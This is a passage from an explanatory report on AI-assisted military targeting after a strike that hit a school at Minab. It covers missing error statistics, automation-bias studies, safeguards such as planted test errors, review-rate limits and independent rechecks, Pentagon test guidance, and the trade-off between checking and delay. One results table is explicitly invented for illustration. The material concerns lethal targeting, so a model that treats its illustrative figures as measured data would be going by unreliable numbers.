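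Public evidence is not enough for anyone outside the military to resolve this. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly agree with each other, but they are anonymous, and the army gave no alternative error rate in its reply. The two descriptions may be more similar than they sound, because a database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list of people. The figure comes from what several officers said about one internal check and is not a measured rate of wrongful killing.

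### Which denominators are missing?

Public records of strikes, like the incidents that Devitt and colleagues analysed, list errors without the total number of decisions made. The first day of the Iran war had more than 1,000 targets and one acknowledged mistake, at Minab, but the error rate was about 0.1% only if every other target was what the staff believed it was. Nobody has published a check of those other targets.

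| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a machine-assisted target wrong? | A few known cases | The number of such targets that someone later checked, right or wrong |
| Do people do better without the machine? | Errors such as Kabul and Uruzgan | The number of comparable targets that people prepared unaided |
| How well do the checks work? | Some anomalies caught after Minab | The number of wrong entries that were there to catch |
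| How much of the database is out of date? | Individual old entries | The number of entries, by the date when someone last observed the site |

Judging whether machine assistance reduces harm requires the number of errors as well as the error rate. Suppose an unaided staff prepares 100 targets a day and gets 2% wrong, while a staff with software prepares 1,000 and gets 0.5% wrong. The second staff has a quarter of the first's error rate but makes five mistakes a day instead of two.

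Investigators would need to check about 2,300 targets of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the error rate, from 2% to 1%, at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to choose the targets at random, because strikes that attract complaints are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

The US military already has a process that could supply some of these figures, the battle damage assessment. It first establishes whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available intelligence to determine what the strike achieved, which can reveal that the target was not what the staff thought. CNN's sources said commanders had not ordered this stage for Minab by early July, although it would almost always follow such an important strike. One source said it could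 not run alongside the independent investigation. A source also told CNN that the Pentagon wanted to avoid another assessment like the one in June 2025, which had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

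## What stops an error from reaching a decision?

Some safeguards affect how an analyst first judges an image, others determine what information accompanies a report, and a few help only after an error has entered a database. Researchers have tested hardly any of them on intelligence staffs. Most of the experiments come from medicine, aviation or online studies, so they can help identify which safeguards are worth testing, but they can't show how many wrong targets each would prevent.

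### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who records a label before the detector's box appears can compare the two, but the West Point cadets worked in that order and still followed some wrong advice.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool, either seeing its advice from the start or giving a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Giving a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

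Rejecting more of a machine's labels doesn't help if the machine is usually right and people are no better at telling which labels are wrong. If a detector gets 95% of its labels right, 20 extra rejections will then include about 19 correct labels.

Software can also force people to think before they see advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a task about the nutrients in meals. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so busy staff might well look for ways round them.

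Telling people to slow down may not reduce their errors. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) had about 200 trainee doctors diagnose written cases without any AI. Those told to be careful and reflective took longer than those told to be quick, but were about as accurate (45% correct against 44.5%). In aviation, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional pilots in a simulator and reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* that prompts to verify automated information had no detectable effect, and that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. A first look is more promising when the analyst has separate evidence to consult, such as a second image.

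### Provenance, dates and linked sources

Provenance that includes serial numbers lets software catch common-source errors. If every statement also carries the date of the original observation, software can flag a building that nobody has examined for, say, two years.

Each claim in an entry needs its own "last checked" date, with separate dates for a building's position and its use. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, and if each review had reset a single date for the whole entry, the entry would have looked current. Warnings about old entries can also become too common to be useful. If 60% of a database is older than the limit, staff will soon learn to dismiss the warnings unless they can start with the entries someone plans to act on.

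Linking each sentence of a summary to its source helps an editor catch claims that no source supports. An editor can click on "fighters" and find that the original report said "men". But the link may be wrong too. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined four early AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. The systems in both studies had to find their own sources, which is harder than summarising a folder of reports.

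Links can also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Trust fell among people who checked the citations.

Links from a summary to its sources can't show what the summary leaves out. In the example of the men loading long objects into a pickup, every line of the shift log could have been perfectly cited, and the log would still have left out the builders with their scaffolding poles. Software could help by listing the source passages that the summary doesn't cite, which would be quicker to scan than all the originals.

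### Displays of uncertainty and explanations

There is some evidence that it helps to show doubt, for example by displaying the launcher's 0.44 beside the fuel tanker's 0.46. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. This works only if the system shows doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and the image classifiers that stayed confident under heavy cloud would have given an analyst no warning.

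Explanations have a worse record. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, so they could have exposed its reliance on irrelevant features.

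| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations did more direct harm, making participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were.

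Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze tasks when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. For a building, this suggests showing two dated satellite images side by side with the new wall marked. A paragraph about why the software classified the site as military could take as long to check as the original evidence.

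### Training and planted errors

Analysts can practise on known machine errors before they encounter unknown ones. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software occasionally fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always enough.

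General training in AI offers weaker protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Wrong advice therefore still lowered the scores of trained doctors. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

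People also get less practice at catching errors when real errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. An intelligence staff could insert old cases with known answers into an analyst's queue in the same way.

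Planting errors in the queue would also provide the error rates missing from the public record. If an analyst misses 20 of 200 planted errors in a month (at ten a day), the true miss rate is probably between about 6% and 15%. The queue would also need planted correct labels to measure how often analysts wrongly reject them.

Analysts may learn to recognise the planted cases from details such as an odd file name or vegetation from an earlier season. The cases also cover only errors that somebody has thought of. Planting them in live work is risky, because another office might copy a false entry before anyone removes it. Software would have to block planted entries from leaving the queue, and testers would have to test that block before relying on it.

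### Limits on approvals

If people approve items faster than they can examine them, most other safeguards stop working. A simple remedy is to limit how many items each person reviews per hour. US federal rules allow each laboratory worker who checks cervical smears for signs of cancer to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, which leaves nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases judged negative, much as an intelligence staff might sample the vehicles that a detector left unmarked.

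*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015) reports a small trial in which five radiologists read 60 scans at their normal pace and 60 at about twice that pace. The number of scans with a major miss rose from six at the normal pace to 16 at the faster pace.

At 100 items per person per day, checking Maven's reported 5,000 targets a day would take 50 full-time reviewers. The laboratory limit was not designed for satellite images, so a staff would have to set its own by measuring how many planted errors people miss at different speeds. A limit doesn't ensure that reviewers examine each item, since someone can click "accept" after two seconds and wait out the remaining time. A commander under pressure can also suspend the limit when it is needed.

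### Rechecking by machine

The changes to Maven after the Minab strike are the most important new safeguard and the least documented. Zee News, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, quotes a person familiar with the changes as saying that the software can now review the intelligence behind a target again and flag "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's work, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, some of which help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

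A machine could plausibly have caught the Minab error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that comparing satellite images or searching the web might have been enough, and notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and refer anomalies to image-comparison software. The software is therefore used only after a person notices something odd. Running the comparison on every planned target would mean that no one had to spot an anomaly first.

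Albergotti's larger claim, that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, is less well supported. It dates from March 2026, before Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. Better detection would not have linked that analyst's remark to the target database.

In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon had just introduced an effort similar to automated anomaly checks, using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. This was probably Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced that month. The official release, Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It promises rigorous testing and less risk of collateral harm, but does not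 mention searching for outdated entries. The same agents could also do that, but the ability to find new options quickly is not evidence that they check old ones.

#### Is the checker independent?

A second program may repeat the first one's mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than expected if the versions had failed independently.

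Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them, so buying a model from another supplier to check the first may catch fewer errors than a staff expects.

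The evidence a checker is given matters at least as much as the checker's design. Software that rereads the target database will find that a ten-year-old entry matches the copies made from it, even if the entry is out of date. A better check would hide the recorded label from the software, give it recent images and public maps, ask what the building is used for, and then compare its answer with the label. This applies the rule about judging first to a machine. The check can still fail, because a public map may be wrong, and an enemy who knows about the check could label a depot as a school.

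Human checks can supply different evidence, too. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) presents the software as a substitute for the staff cut from Central Command's civilian-harm team. If the software and the remaining analysts all start from the same entry, this substitution could increase the number of nominal checks while reducing the number that are independent. Testing with planted errors would show how often the software and the analysts miss the same ones, which is the figure required for the dependence calculation.

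### Making a correction reach every copy

The Yeshiva World notes that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Even after a flag is confirmed, someone has to enter it in the target database, or it could end up like the analyst's 2019 remark.

A useful rule would make one office responsible for the change and require every system that holds a copy to confirm receipt. Planning lists could store a reference to the official entry instead of copying its text, and software could compare version numbers just before approval. If the network is down, the list should at least show when it last received an update. However, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established" for sharing target data.

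Scientific publishing shows how poorly corrections spread without such a rule. *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report, 11 years after it was retracted for falsifying data* (Schneider, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tracks citations of one medical trial. Of 112 later citations whose wording the researchers could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Automatic updating would do better, but it would spread a mistaken correction just as efficiently, so the old entry and the reason for the change have to remain visible.

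### Testing the whole chain

Measuring which errors will reach the commander takes more than a detector's score on test images. Testers can build complete cases with known answers, each with the images, intercepts, database entries and reports that a staff would normally receive. They plant an error in some cases and leave the others sound. The staff works through the cases with its real software and at its real pace, while observers record how each claim changes at every handover. Invented results for 200 planted errors might look like this:

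| Point in the chain | Errors still present | Of these, stated without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's log | 90 | 20 |
| Fused assessment | 80 | 45 |
| Commander's slide | 75 | 70 |

Here the analysts catch more than half of the errors, but the later steps catch few of the rest and remove the doubt attached to most of them. A better detector would not fix those later steps. The testers should also run comparable cases with people alone and with software alone, to see whether the team does better than either. Even if none of 100 planted errors reached the slide, the true rate of errors getting through could be as high as about 3%.

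American guidance now covers much of this testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) called for real operators to perform scenarios from end to end. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), written for tests under realistic conditions, requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the human-machine team and the whole system. They must consider whether users can predict the system's actions and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also keep a set of test data that developers never see, including unfamiliar and erroneous inputs.

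The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice. It tells testers to measure whether users know the system's limits, whether their trust matches its performance in different conditions, and whether they can understand its output when their workload suddenly increases. Test participants should be typical users, not engineers, contractors or specially chosen "golden" crews. That last point is relevant to the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where company engineers worked beside the soldiers.

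The largest gap concerns language models. The manual explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, and the guidebook leaves it to a later edition, but Maven's users already have such models. According to the guidebook, there is also no ready-made measure for the effect of explanations. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

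ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes a project that may help, Mystic Depot, which asks industry for tools that test models on both secret and unclassified work. The tools should show whether people and machines do better together than either does alone. The request suggests that the Pentagon wants this evidence and lacked a standard way to get it.

NATO's public guidance is less detailed than the American guidebook about measures for a human-machine team. The principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021 include traceability and reliability, and its revised 2024 AI strategy calls for shared testing arrangements across the alliance.

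Having guidance also does not ensure that teams follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so those three answers may change. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an earlier review of weapons testing, in which the GAO recommended continuous input from users. The Navy rejected that recommendation for its own policy, saying existing rules already required collaboration with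 operators and testers.

### What does a slower check cost?

Delay can also kill people. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* gives the example of hundreds of drones and missiles approaching within a few hours, when no human team could decide in time which to intercept. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the broader military argument that whoever observes, decides and acts fastest has an advantage. A staff that spends an hour confirming a launcher's identity may lose track of the launcher, which may fire in the meantime.

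Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counters that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts think less time for review means more errors. It gives no measurements, though the radiologists' results are consistent with this view. Feldstein's argument is about strategy and does not show that any particular check is worth the delay.

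That depends on the case. A check is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the identification is wrong, c the chance that the check would catch the error, H the harm from acting on it and D the harm from the delay. If 1% of identifications are wrong and the check catches 60% of them, acting on an error must be at least 167 times as harmful as the delay. For an incoming missile, even a minute's delay could fail that test. For a building that has stood in the same place for years, a delay of ten minutes will usually pass it easily.

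A fresh look at planned targets also takes only modest labour. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites comes to 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The argument for speed therefore holds for missile defence and some moving targets, but it gives little reason to skip a fresh look at a fixed site before the first day of a planned campaign.

It is harder to decide how much to halt once a serious error has come to light. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of any American rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete halt could leave troops exposed. A narrower rule could suspend only planned strikes on sites with the same weakness, such as buildings whose use nobody had recently confirmed, until someone rechecked them. By O'Connor's figures, the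 forces attacking Iran had struck 13,000 targets after a month, most of them after the day the school was hit, so most of the sites could still have been rechecked after that strike.
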